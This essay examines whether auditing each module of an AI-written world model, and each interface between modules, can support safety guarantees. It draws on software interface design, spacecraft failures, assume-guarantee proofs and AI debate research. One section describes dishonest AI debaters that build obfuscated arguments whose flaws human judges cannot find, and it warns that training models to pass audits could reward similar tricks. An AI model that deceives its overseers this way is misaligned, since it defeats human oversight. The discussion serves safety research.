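*Formal Conjectures* offers evidence that examples and attempted refutations work on a larger scale. More than a third of its statements test definitions or develop their basic properties. AI systems also try to prove and disprove the open problems, and people who inspect the results mostly find badly written statements rather than mathematical discoveries. The AI system does not need to understand what the author intended, because once it produces a surprising result, a mathematician can see what went wrong.

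These methods make it easier to trace a module's consequences, the task people did worst on in the experiments. They help less with judging whether the module is true, because the engineer can reject an example only if she knows what would really happen. She has seen many winter evenings but may never have seen a cold spell during a lockdown. Ammann also proposes checking new observations against the model while it is in use. This could correct a figure that is slightly wrong every day, but an error that matters only in a rare event might not show up until it has caused a blackout.

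None of these studies had domain experts check an AI-written model of their own subject. They support showing experts well-chosen examples of a model's behaviour as well as its rules, but they don't measure how often an epidemiologist or a grid engineer would find a serious error.

### Concepts that no expert holds

All these methods assume that somebody understands what the module is about. An AI system might predict demand best with a variable that matches no concept engineers have, such as a combination of the weather, the day's news and people's habits that works for reasons nobody knows. Even if the rule were short, readable and easy to simulate, an engineer could not judge whether the variable should have risen on a particular day. Lahiri's approach would have no user to consult, because nobody has any intention or expectation about such a variable.

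People could try to learn the new concept. *Formal Conjectures* introduces definitions together with proven statements about how they should behave, and engineers could explore an unfamiliar variable similarly, by asking what raises it, what lowers it and when it stops being useful. If they succeeded, they would become the experts the module lacks. But this could take years, and they would have to work out whether the variable captured anything at all, whereas in mathematics people usually know what they want a definition to capture before they write it.

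Engineers could also ignore the variable and check only the module's predictions of demand. They would be treating the module as a black box, even though they could read every line of it. This might be enough for ordinary days, of which they have thousands of records, but it would give them little reason to trust the module in conditions nobody has observed.

If that is too risky, the designers could instead use a nondeterministic range of demand that an engineer can judge for herself. The safety proof would then not depend on the unfamiliar variable, but the controller would lose any accuracy the variable had added.

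## What a module's interface states and what it leaves out

Even an engineer who has checked every line of the grid module depends on its inputs from other modules. She sees only the value of *a*, the level of activity, and did not write the rule that sets it. The argument for modular auditing therefore holds only if the interfaces state everything that matters between modules. But some of the best-known advice from more than fifty years of work on software interfaces is to state as little as possible.

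### Hiding a design decision

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program generates every rotation of each line of text by repeatedly moving the line's first word to the end, then lists all the rotations in alphabetical order.

The conventional design made each step a module, so one module read the lines, another rotated them, and others sorted and printed the results. All of these modules relied on how the lines were stored in memory, with four characters packed into each unit of storage. A programmer who changed the packing would have had to change every module.

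In Parnas's alternative, each module contained a design decision that the other modules did not depend on. Only one module dealt with storage. The others could call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 10, and it returned that character however the line was stored. This principle is called information hiding. Parnas used it to find an error in his own design. His rotation module guaranteed a particular order for the rotations. No other module needed that order, and guaranteeing it ruled out a version that produced the rotations in alphabetical order from the start.

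Parnas listed three expected benefits of modules. Separate groups could write them with little need to communicate, programmers could change one module drastically without touching the rest, and people could study the system one module at a time. A modular audit depends on the third benefit. Parnas offered no measurements to support it, only his "subjective judgment" that readers could understand his second design in parts and the conventional one only as a whole.

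In his program, nobody outside the storage module had to know about the packing, because "the third character of the second word" has a definite meaning and the module either returned that character or did not. In a world model, an epidemic module's prediction of how many people will be infected has no such definition to check it against. How far anyone should rely on the prediction depends partly on whether the module counts people without symptoms and whether it treats a city and a village alike. Keeping these choices inside the module lets the engineer replace it without rewriting the modules around it, but an auditor may need to know about them.

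Part of this conflict is easy to remove. Information hiding limits what other modules can depend on, not what people can read, so designers could hide a choice from the rest of the model and still show it to the auditors. Parnas expected programmers to keep several representations of a program, one for running it and others for changing, documenting and understanding it. But if the designers tell a grid engineer that she can ignore the inside of the epidemic module, she probably will, and she couldn't judge most of it even if she read it.

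### When hiding does little harm

Some systems have parts that affect one another so weakly that an expert studying one part loses little by ignoring the details of the others. The economist Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

His example was a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles barely insulate. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, temperatures within each room soon even out, but differences between rooms last much longer. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and heat passes a hundred times more easily through a partition than through the wall between the rooms. If a difference within a room halves every 21 minutes, a difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve.

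Simon's general result was that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change. Like those thermometer readings, an interface variable such as *a* is meant to summarise everything about one part that matters to another.

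Only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property, but Simon thought it was common in nature. He also admitted that complex systems without it "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", so the property may seem common because we understand the systems that have it. The fact that epidemiology and grid engineering are separate subjects is therefore only weak evidence that epidemics and grids are nearly separate systems.

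Simon thought that an economy was nearly decomposable, with consumption as the main exception because it has strong links to most of the other parts. People's behaviour has the same position in the lockdown model. The variable *a* already affects both infections and electricity, and a fuller model would also connect it to transport, schools and tax revenue. Of the model's variables, *a* is the most likely to lose something important when summarised as one number.

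Safety specifications make the problem worse because they are often about extremes. A correct figure for national electricity demand won't show that people working from home have overloaded a line to one suburb. The links between modules may also change in strength. On an ordinary day, an epidemic has almost no effect on the crews who repair power lines, so a modeller with years of ordinary data would have good reason to leave that link out. During a lockdown, it could be one of the strongest links in the model.

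### Stating assumptions and guarantees

Authors can state more about a module without exposing its inner workings by writing a contract, which says what the module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. To define this exactly, call any complete record of a module's inputs and outputs over time a behaviour. Let *M* be the set of behaviours that the module allows, *A* the set that satisfies the assumptions, and *G* the set that satisfies the guarantees. The module meets its contract if

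*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

If a behavior the module allows satisfies the contract's assumptions, it also satisfies the guarantees. If the assumptions fail, the contract does not constrain the outputs.

A contract for the grid module might cover:

- Units: *a* is a share of the normal level, and demand is in gigawatts.
- Ranges: if *a* lies between 0.5 and 1, demand lies between 28 and 40 gigawatts.
- Timing: *a* changes at most once a day, and demand responds the next day.
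- Error: on at least 99 days in 100, actual demand is within 2 gigawatts of the module's figure.

Dalrymple wanted AI systems to prove guarantees of a similar form. If a precondition is true of part of a system at one time, then the probability that a postcondition is true at a later time lies within stated bounds.

The items in the contract need different kinds of evidence. A program can prove the range from the formula 16 + 24*a*, but the error bound is a claim about the real grid, so the engineer has to support it with records and her own knowledge.

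Contracts also help settle who is responsible for a mistake. If another module sets *a* to 0.3, a value for which the engineer never claimed her formula would work, the fault lies with whoever connected the two modules. Whether many contracts combine into a guarantee for the whole model is a separate problem. But a single connection can fail even when both modules meet their contracts.

### Two readings of one variable

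In the lockdown model, *a* stands for the level of activity in society. The epidemiologist takes this to mean contact between people, since that is how the disease spreads. The grid engineer takes it to mean activity that uses electricity. In normal times both kinds of activity are at 100 per cent, so the two readings give the same result.

Suppose that a lockdown really does halve contacts. People still cook, heat their homes and use computers, and many factories stay open, so activity that uses electricity falls by only 15 per cent. The right value for the grid module is then 0.85, and demand is

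16 + 24 × 0.85 = 36.4 gigawatts

But the policy module sends 0.5 to both modules, so the model predicts 28 gigawatts. A controller relying on this prediction would be 8.4 gigawatts short, the output of several large power stations.

Both experts were right to approve their modules. Transmission does halve when contacts halve, and demand would fall to 28 gigawatts if half of all activity that uses electricity stopped. A type checker would accept the connection between the modules because both ends are shares between 0 and 1. Comparing units would not help because shares have none. The contract doesn't prevent the mistake either, since 0.5 is within the range the engineer allowed. Actual demand falls outside her error bound, but nobody would find out until the lockdown had begun.

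Once somebody notices the ambiguity, the software can stop it from happening again. The designers could define two types, one for the share of normal contacts and another for the share of normal electricity-using activity, and the checker would reject any direct connection between them. The model would also need a rule for converting contacts into electricity use. This rule belongs to neither expert's subject, so it needs someone with the overlapping competence Polanyi described.

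A hurried repair could make matters worse. After one lockdown, the engineer might see that demand had been 36.4 gigawatts and change her rule to 32.8 + 7.2*a*. The new rule gives the right figure for both normal days and the lockdown, but the 32.8 gigawatts no longer stand for uses that continue whatever happens, and the two meanings of *a* are still mixed up. If someone later adds a module for strikes, in which *a* really is electricity-using activity, a strike that halves *a* will cut demand to 28 gigawatts while the model predicts 36.4. Climate modellers once made a related repair when they adjusted the heat and water passing between ocean and atmosphere modules.

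The nondeterministic range for *a*, from 0.5 to 1, would have covered the true demand, but only by luck, because it was meant to allow for people who disobey the lockdown, not for confusion about what *a* means.

### A spacecraft lost to a unit

Engineers have lost spacecraft through failures at interfaces, and the official inquiries detail what the people on each side knew. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter disappeared on 23 September 1999, just after it began the manoeuvre to enter orbit around Mars. The *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a data file. Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft from Denver, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California navigated it. The orbiter often fired its small thrusters to control its orientation, which also pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the push from each firing and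 wrote it to the file for the navigators.

The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software gave its results in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. A later estimate put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, and the orbiter could not have survived below 80.

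A type checker that tracked units would probably have caught this error, but only if someone had recorded the unit where the figures originated. If a programmer had copied a figure in pound-seconds into a field labelled newton-seconds, the code would have passed the check with the error still in it. Still, typed interfaces prevent this kind of mistake well, and catching it requires no judgement about Mars or spacecraft.

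The people involved also missed several chances to find it. Formatting problems kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it in April, they could see that something was wrong with the figures. But the error was hard to pin down because tracking from Earth measured movement along the line of sight, and most of each push was at right angles to that. The navigators raised their concerns by e-mail instead of through the formal system for reporting anomalies.

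The navigators also knew too little about the spacecraft. They assumed it was much like an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panel was asymmetrical, so sunlight turned the spacecraft and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the orbiter every day, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The orbiter calculated the effects of its thruster firings in the right units and sent the results to Earth. The navigators didn't learn about these figures until long after launch, and the board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

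An interface would not normally include any of this background. The board recommended more face-to-face contact between teams with critical interfaces on a second spacecraft already on its way to Mars, such as having a navigator work alongside the guidance and control group. Parnas's readers had hoped good modules would reduce the need for such contact.

### A rocket lost to an old assumption

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software that measured the rocket's orientation and movement came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was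 too large and the conversion failed.

The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. An identical backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The rocket's main computer treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running because Ariane 4 had once needed it to, in case somebody interrupted the countdown at the last moment.

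The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed these values had physical limits or a large margin of safety and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload down. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together. But the documentation was so large that it effectively hid the assumption from any outside reviewer, and the specification did not state the operating limits that followed from it. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, although a ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the fault.

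Catching the two errors would have required different checks. The Mars mission's software violated a correct specification, so comparing the software with the specification would have been enough. The same comparison would have found no error in Ariane's software, which did what its specification required. That specification lacked a condition that had never needed stating because it was always true for the old rocket.

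In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blamed the loss of Ariane 5 on reusing the module without a contract. They noted that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a mission document but not in the code, where anyone reusing the module would have seen it. The inquiry board similarly recommended that every mission-critical device come with a statement of its limits.

Ken Garlington objected in an online discussion of the article. The contract would have added a line requiring the horizontal bias to be no greater than some maximum, and he asked what information this line would have made the team find. The question is a good one because the engineers already believed the value would stay within the limit. They could have written down the condition, assumed it held and launched the rocket unchanged.

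A world model improves on this in one way, because the rocket's trajectory would itself be the output of a module. Once someone connected that module to the measuring unit, a program could compare the trajectory's range of values with the unit's limit and reject the connection, even if no engineer suspected a problem. But the engineers would still have had to write down both the limit and the range, and in 1996 the specification contained neither. Contracts therefore give much less protection against assumptions that seem too obvious to mention than against those someone has thought to write down.

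### Judgements at a boundary

Whoever connects two modules makes several judgements that neither module contains:

- What a variable means. The people on each side have to be describing the same thing, as the two readers of *a* were not.
- Which variables cross. The lockdown model has a wire for activity but none for the repair crews.
- What the variable averages away. One national figure for daily demand leaves out the evening peak and the differences between regions.
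- Where each module is valid. An engineer may have fitted 16 + 24*a* to public holidays, when *a* never fell below 0.8, and have no evidence for 0.5.
- Which errors are correlated. If two modules each have a one in 20 chance of being badly wrong, the chance that both are is one in 400 if their errors are independent, but one in 20 if the errors always occur together. Ariane's backup gave no protection because it ran the same software.

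The last item is especially important when AI systems write the model. Two modules on different subjects look independent, and different experts will have audited them, but one language model may have written both from the same mistaken report.

Omitted variables are the hardest of these for an auditor to examine. Simon observed that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so we can describe the world briefly if our language lets us leave absent connections unmentioned. But leaving them unmentioned makes a model harder to audit. A model with 20 modules has 190 pairs of modules. If a diagram shows wires between 30 of them, the other 160 look the same whether an expert considered a connection and rejected it or nobody ever thought of it. Authors could record the connections they rejected and why, so that a reviewer could at least see which pairs nobody had discussed.

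Choices about averaging can also be unfair. In a footnote to his thesis, Dalrymple warned that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that in areas such as crime or social outcomes both the parameters and the structure can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways". The lockdown model has a structure of this kind, because it uses one value of *a* for everybody. Office workers may cut their contacts by 80 per cent while nurses and delivery drivers hardly cut theirs at all. The epidemiologist could approve a correct average, and the model would still not show that most of the remaining infections were among people who could not stay at home.

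Dalrymple attached his footnote to a list of criteria for choosing where to apply the programme's tools. The criteria included a requirement for data free of systemic bias or a plan to deal with it. That requirement could steer a project away from modelling crime. It would help less with an epidemic model, because the data for each group could be sound and the bias could enter when somebody decided to pass a single number to the next module.

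### Working together without agreeing

Thin interfaces are arguably enough. If specialists had to agree on every meaning before working together, hardly any large science would get done. Historians and sociologists have described several cases in which people cooperated well with much less agreement.

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared physics to trade between peoples with different languages and customs. They can agree on how much grain to give for a pot even if one side cooks in it and the other uses it only in ceremonies. Galison called the places where theorists, experimenters and engineers coordinate in this way "trading zones". People there often use a simplified shared language, like the pidgins that traders develop. For example, physicists who worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War learned to express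 electromagnetic field theory as the kind of circuit calculation that radio engineers already used, so the engineers could use the results without learning the theory.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) found something similar at a zoology museum in Berkeley, in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*. The museum relied on amateur naturalists and trappers to collect animals. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how changes in the environment affect evolution, but the collectors didn't have to share this interest. They only had to preserve each animal properly and record where and when they caught it. Star and Griesemer called such specimens, records and maps boundary objects, things that different groups can use for their own purposes while still recognising them as the same thing.

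On this view, the epidemiologist and the grid engineer need only a number that works well enough in both modules, much as the museum's forms worked for both trappers and zoologists. They don't need a common theory of human activity. This seems right, and it implies that a modular model doesn't require complete agreement about what everything means.

But in both examples, people who shared only a limited language had enough contact to notice when an exchange had gone wrong and try to correct it. A radar engineer whose circuit did not work could go back to the physicist who had done the calculation. Grinnell gave his collectors detailed instructions and could ask them about a puzzling record. If an AI system writes the epidemic module, the grid module and the wire between them, and each expert sees only one module, neither expert has any occasion to ask what "activity" means in the other module.

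To address this need among researchers in ARIA's own programme, Dalrymple planned quarterly workshops where teams whose work shared an interface could agree on the syntax and meaning of the information passing between them. He was less definite about the people who would audit a model, but he did propose that AI systems take part in structured discussions of a model's components "with humans or potentially with each other", somewhat like programmers' code reviews.

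Discussion between AI systems might clear up some misunderstandings. A language model knows something about both epidemics and electricity, so it could well ask whether *a* means contacts or power use, which two specialists who never meet would not ask. It would be less likely to ask if it had written both modules itself with the same confused idea of activity. If the AI systems settled the question between themselves, they would have made one more decision about the boundary that no expert had examined, so they would be more useful for finding such questions than for answering them.

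Designers could have people check the boundary between modules with little effort. Before showing the epidemiologist and the engineer each other's modules, they could ask both to describe an ordinary Tuesday on which *a* is 0.5. The epidemiologist might describe people who stay at home most of the day and meet half as many others as usual, while the engineer might describe idle factories and dark offices. Anybody who read the two answers side by side would see that the experts interpret *a* differently, and neither expert would have to learn the other's formulas.

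The same exercise would probably not uncover the missing repair crews, because neither expert has a variable that would bring the crews to mind. To find this omission, someone who has run a grid through a bad winter would have to ask what else a lockdown changes that the power supply depends on.

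## Whether audited modules add up to an audited model

Even if somebody asks about the repair crews, the experts settle what "activity" means, and every module and interface passes its audit, the case for modular auditing still depends on its third premise, that sound modules and sound interfaces make a sound model. Computer scientists have worked on this step for forty years and can prove part of it.

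### Chaining guarantees together

The standard method for verifying a system module by module is assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) traces it to a 1985 paper by Amir Pnueli. A verifier can rarely prove much about a module alone, because the module's behaviour depends on what the other modules send it. So the verifier first proves each module's guarantee on the assumption that the module's inputs stay within certain limits, then proves that the other modules' guarantees keep the inputs within those limits.

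Capucci and Myers state the rule for modules like those in the lockdown model. Somebody first decides which states count as safe. Each module then has to meet two conditions:

- If the state is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

The connections between modules also need a proof that the modules' guarantees, together with any assumptions about the world outside the model, imply every module's assumptions. If all this holds and every module starts in a safe state, the whole model stays in safe states.

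The policy and grid modules are a simple example. Suppose the grid module's safe range for demand is 28 to 40 gigawatts, and the module assumes that *a* lies between 0.5 and 1. Its rule, 16 + 24*a*, gives 28 for the lowest allowed input and 40 for the highest, so the next day's demand is always safe. The policy module outputs only 0.5 or 1, which satisfies the assumption. Demand starts at 40, so it never leaves the safe range. The verifier does not have to analyze the epidemic to prove this.

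This saves a lot of work in larger models. Ten modules with 100 states each have 10²⁰ combined states, but a verifier that can check the modules one at a time needs to examine only 1,000 states, plus the connections between modules.

### Modules that depend on each other

The grid module depends on the policy module but not the other way round, so the argument runs in one direction. When two modules depend on each other, a careless version of the argument can "prove" something false. Suppose two engineers each truthfully guarantee that their own region has power whenever the neighbouring region does. Both guarantees still hold if both regions are dark, so together they don't prove that either region has power.

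Adding a time delay solves this problem. Say each region will have power in the next minute if the other has it now. If both have power at the start, both will have it after one minute, then after two, and so on. Capucci and Myers's rule works this way because a module's output depends only on its present state, while its inputs affect only its next state. Modules that respond to each other instantly, as currents in an electrical network nearly do, need a different argument.

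Even with the delay, separate guarantees may be too weak. Suppose the government adopts a stricter lockdown that cuts *a* to 0.3. Infections then fall during a lockdown, because the transmission rate of 0.09 is below the recovery rate of 0.1. If the infected share starts at 1 per cent or less, it can never exceed 1.44 per cent in the connected model, because it grows by at most a fifth on each of the two days before a lockdown takes effect.

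But separate guarantees about each module's states and outputs cannot establish this limit. The policy module can guarantee only that its output *a* is either 0.3 or 1, which would allow *a* to stay at 1 while infections kept growing. The limit depends on *a* dropping soon after infections rise, which is a relation between the two modules. A richer contract could state this relation, but it would repeat most of the policy module's rule. The verifier could also treat the two modules as one, but then somebody would have to judge the epidemic and the government's behaviour together.

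Someone also has to find the contracts. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, write that designing contracts is much harder than using given ones, especially when the reasoning is circular. According to *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012), the main challenge is to find a small enough assumption automatically. Dalrymple and colleagues mention methods that infer both the division into components and the contracts between them. Such methods would make proofs easier to find, but they would choose an assumption because the proof needs it, so an expert would still have to judge whether it is true.

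### Why stability needs slack

The most original part of Capucci and Myers's paper concerns stability. In the sense they use, a system is stable if it stays near its equilibrium after a disturbance and eventually returns to it, apart from an error that depends on how large the continuing disturbances are. Engineers can prove this without solving the system's equations if they find a Lyapunov function, a quantity φ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. It has to satisfy

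rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − κ(φ)

Here α measures the incoming disturbance and κ measures how strongly the system damps it. When the input is calm, φ shrinks towards zero.

Two stable modules can form an unstable whole. Suppose the disturbance in each of two regional grids halves every hour, but each grid also picks up a fraction *k* of the other's disturbance. If the disturbances are *x* and *y*, their total an hour later is (0.5 + *k*)(*x* + *y*). With *k* = 0.3, the total falls by 20 per cent an hour. With *k* = 0.6, it grows by 10 per cent an hour. An engineer who examined either grid alone would correctly call it stable for both values of *k*.

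Capucci and Myers address this by assigning each connection a "slack", which is roughly how much of the modules' damping it uses up. Slacks add together as the model grows, and the whole model is provably stable only if enough damping remains. This improves on checking the modules separately because it requires someone to calculate the total.

The result covers only differential equations near a known equilibrium. The more general rule covers only properties of the form "the model never enters an unsafe state", so it could not express that power always returns after a blackout. ARIA funded the work, and its two authors leave such properties and practical software to future work.

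### Consistency and correctness

Composition theorems carry properties of the modules, as written, over to the combined model, without checking whether the modules are correct. If somebody mistypes the grid module's rule as 16 + 42*a*, the same argument proves just as rigorously that demand stays between 37 and 58 gigawatts.

Under another rule in the paper, a property proved for a simple model also holds for any detailed model that the simple one follows closely enough. A verifier could use this rule to replace a model of every household with the formula for total demand. It could not use the rule to prove anything about the actual grid, because the grid is not a mathematical object and nobody can prove that a model follows it.

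Ammann suggests that scientific models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness because the evidence is of many kinds and it is uncertain what causes what. Consistency is a sensible target here because she wants the models to be easier to audit and more useful to scientists and decision-makers, and does not intend them to certify an autonomous AI system.

A set of modules is consistent if at least one possible course of events satisfies all of them. Suppose the epidemic module predicts that a tenth of all workers will be ill in March, while a hospital module assumes full staffing that month. If both modules refer to the same variable, a program can find the contradiction. The program cannot determine which module is wrong, and an AI system could remove the contradiction by changing the correct one.

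Safety proofs also need the modules to be consistent. If two modules contradict each other, no course of events satisfies the whole model. The statement "every course of events that the model allows is safe" is then true because there are none, and a verifier could certify any controller. A consistency check prevents this, but a controller for a real grid also needs the model to be correct, at least about whatever could cause a blackout.

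### The arithmetic of two hundred modules

Even good audits leave some errors, and these add up. Suppose a model has 200 modules and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

For a 95 per cent chance that the whole set is right, each module would need a probability of being right of about 0.9997, or roughly one wrong module in 3,900. Few human checks are that reliable. Expert review of formal mathematics, for example, left at least 14 unfaithful statements in a sample of 100.

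The connections between modules are harder still to audit. Two hundred modules form 19,900 pairs, and in each pair one module might affect the other. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each pair, they would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. If they misjudged only one pair in 10,000 on average, they would have about a 14 per cent chance of getting every pair right. These figures leave out effects that depend on three modules at once, such as those of a cold spell during a lockdown when many engineers are ill, and 200 modules form more than 1.3 million sets of three.

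Defenders of modular auditing can reasonably reply to these figures that many errors have no effect on safety. If only one faulty module in ten could affect the specification, the chance that no module has a dangerous error rises from 13 to about 82 per cent. Conservative bounds also absorb some of the remaining errors. A grid module that allows any demand between 28 and 40 gigawatts is still correct if actual demand is 36.4 gigawatts.

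Errors are also not independent. If each module has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the same misunderstanding spoils either all 200 modules or none, the chance that all are right is 99 per cent. This is not very reassuring, because when the model failed, every module would be wrong and comparing them would not reveal it. Dependence can also make an error somewhere in the model more likely. If the modules have the same 1 per cent error rate but their errors rarely coincide, nearly every version of the model could contain one. The 13 per cent figure, which assumes independence, therefore shows only that approval of every part can be weak evidence for the whole.

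Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of the same form, (1 − ε)ⁿ, for a model's errors over time, but there n is the number of steps instead of modules. A module with a wrong formula is wrong every day, so its chance of error should be counted once, not once a day. If a module has a 1 per cent chance of being permanently wrong and is otherwise always right, its chance of being right for a whole year is 99 per cent. Counting that 1 per cent chance again each day would give 0.99³⁶⁵, which is less than 3 per cent. Engineers can also reduce the number of steps by asking for guarantees over shorter periods, but they can reduce the number of modules only by merging them, which makes each one harder to audit, or by leaving things out of the model.

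### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A low error rate is less useful if nobody can find the remaining errors. Researchers ran into this problem while testing AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and split the dispute into smaller and smaller questions until a person can settle one.

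*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but neither could find the mistake in. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It has many steps, and a few false ones are enough to invalidate it. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. Since a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

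Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but if she could reliably say which, she could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example. They found no comparable solution for their physics questions, where honest arguments, like dishonest ones, were long and fragile.

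Checking a few steps at random would not help much. If one of 200 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The judge also cannot always ask for a readable version of the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that that version may be far too long to write out, even when an AI system's own calculation is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite several.

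*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules for the debate. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover must then choose one of these claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover cannot show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins and the doubtful argument fails.

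Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. An honest prover also wins, but only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Without one, the protocol rejects true conclusions along with false ones, giving up some usefulness for safety. The method also assumes that people can judge the smallest questions correctly.

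People also need to check proofs of this kind. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

The stability condition applies to modular world models, where the argument "all 200 modules are right, so the model is right" is very unstable. If the probability that each module is right falls from about 0.9997 to 0.99, the probability that all 200 are right falls from about 95 to 13 per cent, and no expert could say which of those two module probabilities applies to her own module. A stable argument would have to show that the controller stays safe even if several modules are wrong, for instance because it keeps enough power in reserve. Designers would have to plan for such an argument from the start, because more careful auditing cannot add reserve capacity.

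The comparison has limits. A debater invents steps to win, whereas an AI system that writes a world model may make honest mistakes. Training it to produce models that pass audits could reward similar tricks, however. World models also predict things that people can observe. Physicists rejected OPERA's neutrino result without finding the loose connector, and engineers could likewise reject a grid model that was wrong about last winter, even if nobody could find the faulty module.

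### Routes to harm that no module describes

Unlike an obfuscated argument, where the flaw is in one of the steps, a world model can also fail because of something missing from all its modules. For example, if a lockdown keeps repair crews at home, a power line downed by a storm may stay out of service for a week instead of a day. The epidemic, policy and grid modules may all be correct, but with no module for repairs, even a review of every pair of modules would miss the problem.

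The definition of guaranteed safe AI rules out such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where feasible. This requirement applies to the whole model, and no composition theorem can establish that it is met, because these theorems start from a given list of modules and don't show whether the list is complete.

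Debate at least allows for this objection. Barnes and Christiano count an argument as flawed if a claim does not follow from the smaller claims meant to support it, even when those are all true. An organisation auditing a world model could similarly appoint people to argue that the modules together are not enough.

Capucci and Myers's rule requires an explicit assumption about everything outside the model, and these people might begin there. For the grid, the assumption might be that no outside event ever removes more than 2 gigawatts of supply. Storms, strikes and sabotage could all make it false. Asking people from many fields how it could be false is easier than asking them to list everything that might be missing from the model. But the assumption covers only causes that act through supply, and if the limit has to be 20 gigawatts to be credible, there may be no controller that can meet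 the specification.

A capable controller makes omissions more dangerous. If the model treats every line as repairable within a day, plans that run the lines close to their limits will look cheap and safe. A controller that searches for the cheapest plan it can prove safe will tend to choose these plans, and so will depend on the missing crews more than a cautious operator would. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar effect for specifications, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

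### The critics and Ammann's reply

Some critics think these problems defeat the whole approach. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that its proofs would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gave the example of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land. Dickson also thought that a proof about the physical world would need very detailed data about its starting conditions, and that any guarantee would hold for short periods at best. He would have objected less if advocates had promised rough estimates of failure rates instead of proofs.

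Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that large neural networks are too complicated to verify from their weights, and that reality is complicated and partly unknown. The second point applies fully to the world model, but the first has less force against a gatekeeper, which checks an AI system's proposed actions without anyone having to understand the network.

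Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. An overapproximation can leave unknown values open, so it does not need complete data about the starting conditions. This answers Dickson's point about data well and also deals with many errors in numbers. It deals with omissions much less well, because nobody can bound the effect of a cause they have not thought of, except through a general assumption like the one about lost supply.

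Ammann's second defence is a runtime monitor, which switches control to a more cautious backup if new observations depart from the model's predictions. Her example of a useful but imperfect model is the simulation in which Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned to play. The simulation represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody had proved how accurate the springs were, but a monitor could have detected when the real ball behaved differently from the simulated one.

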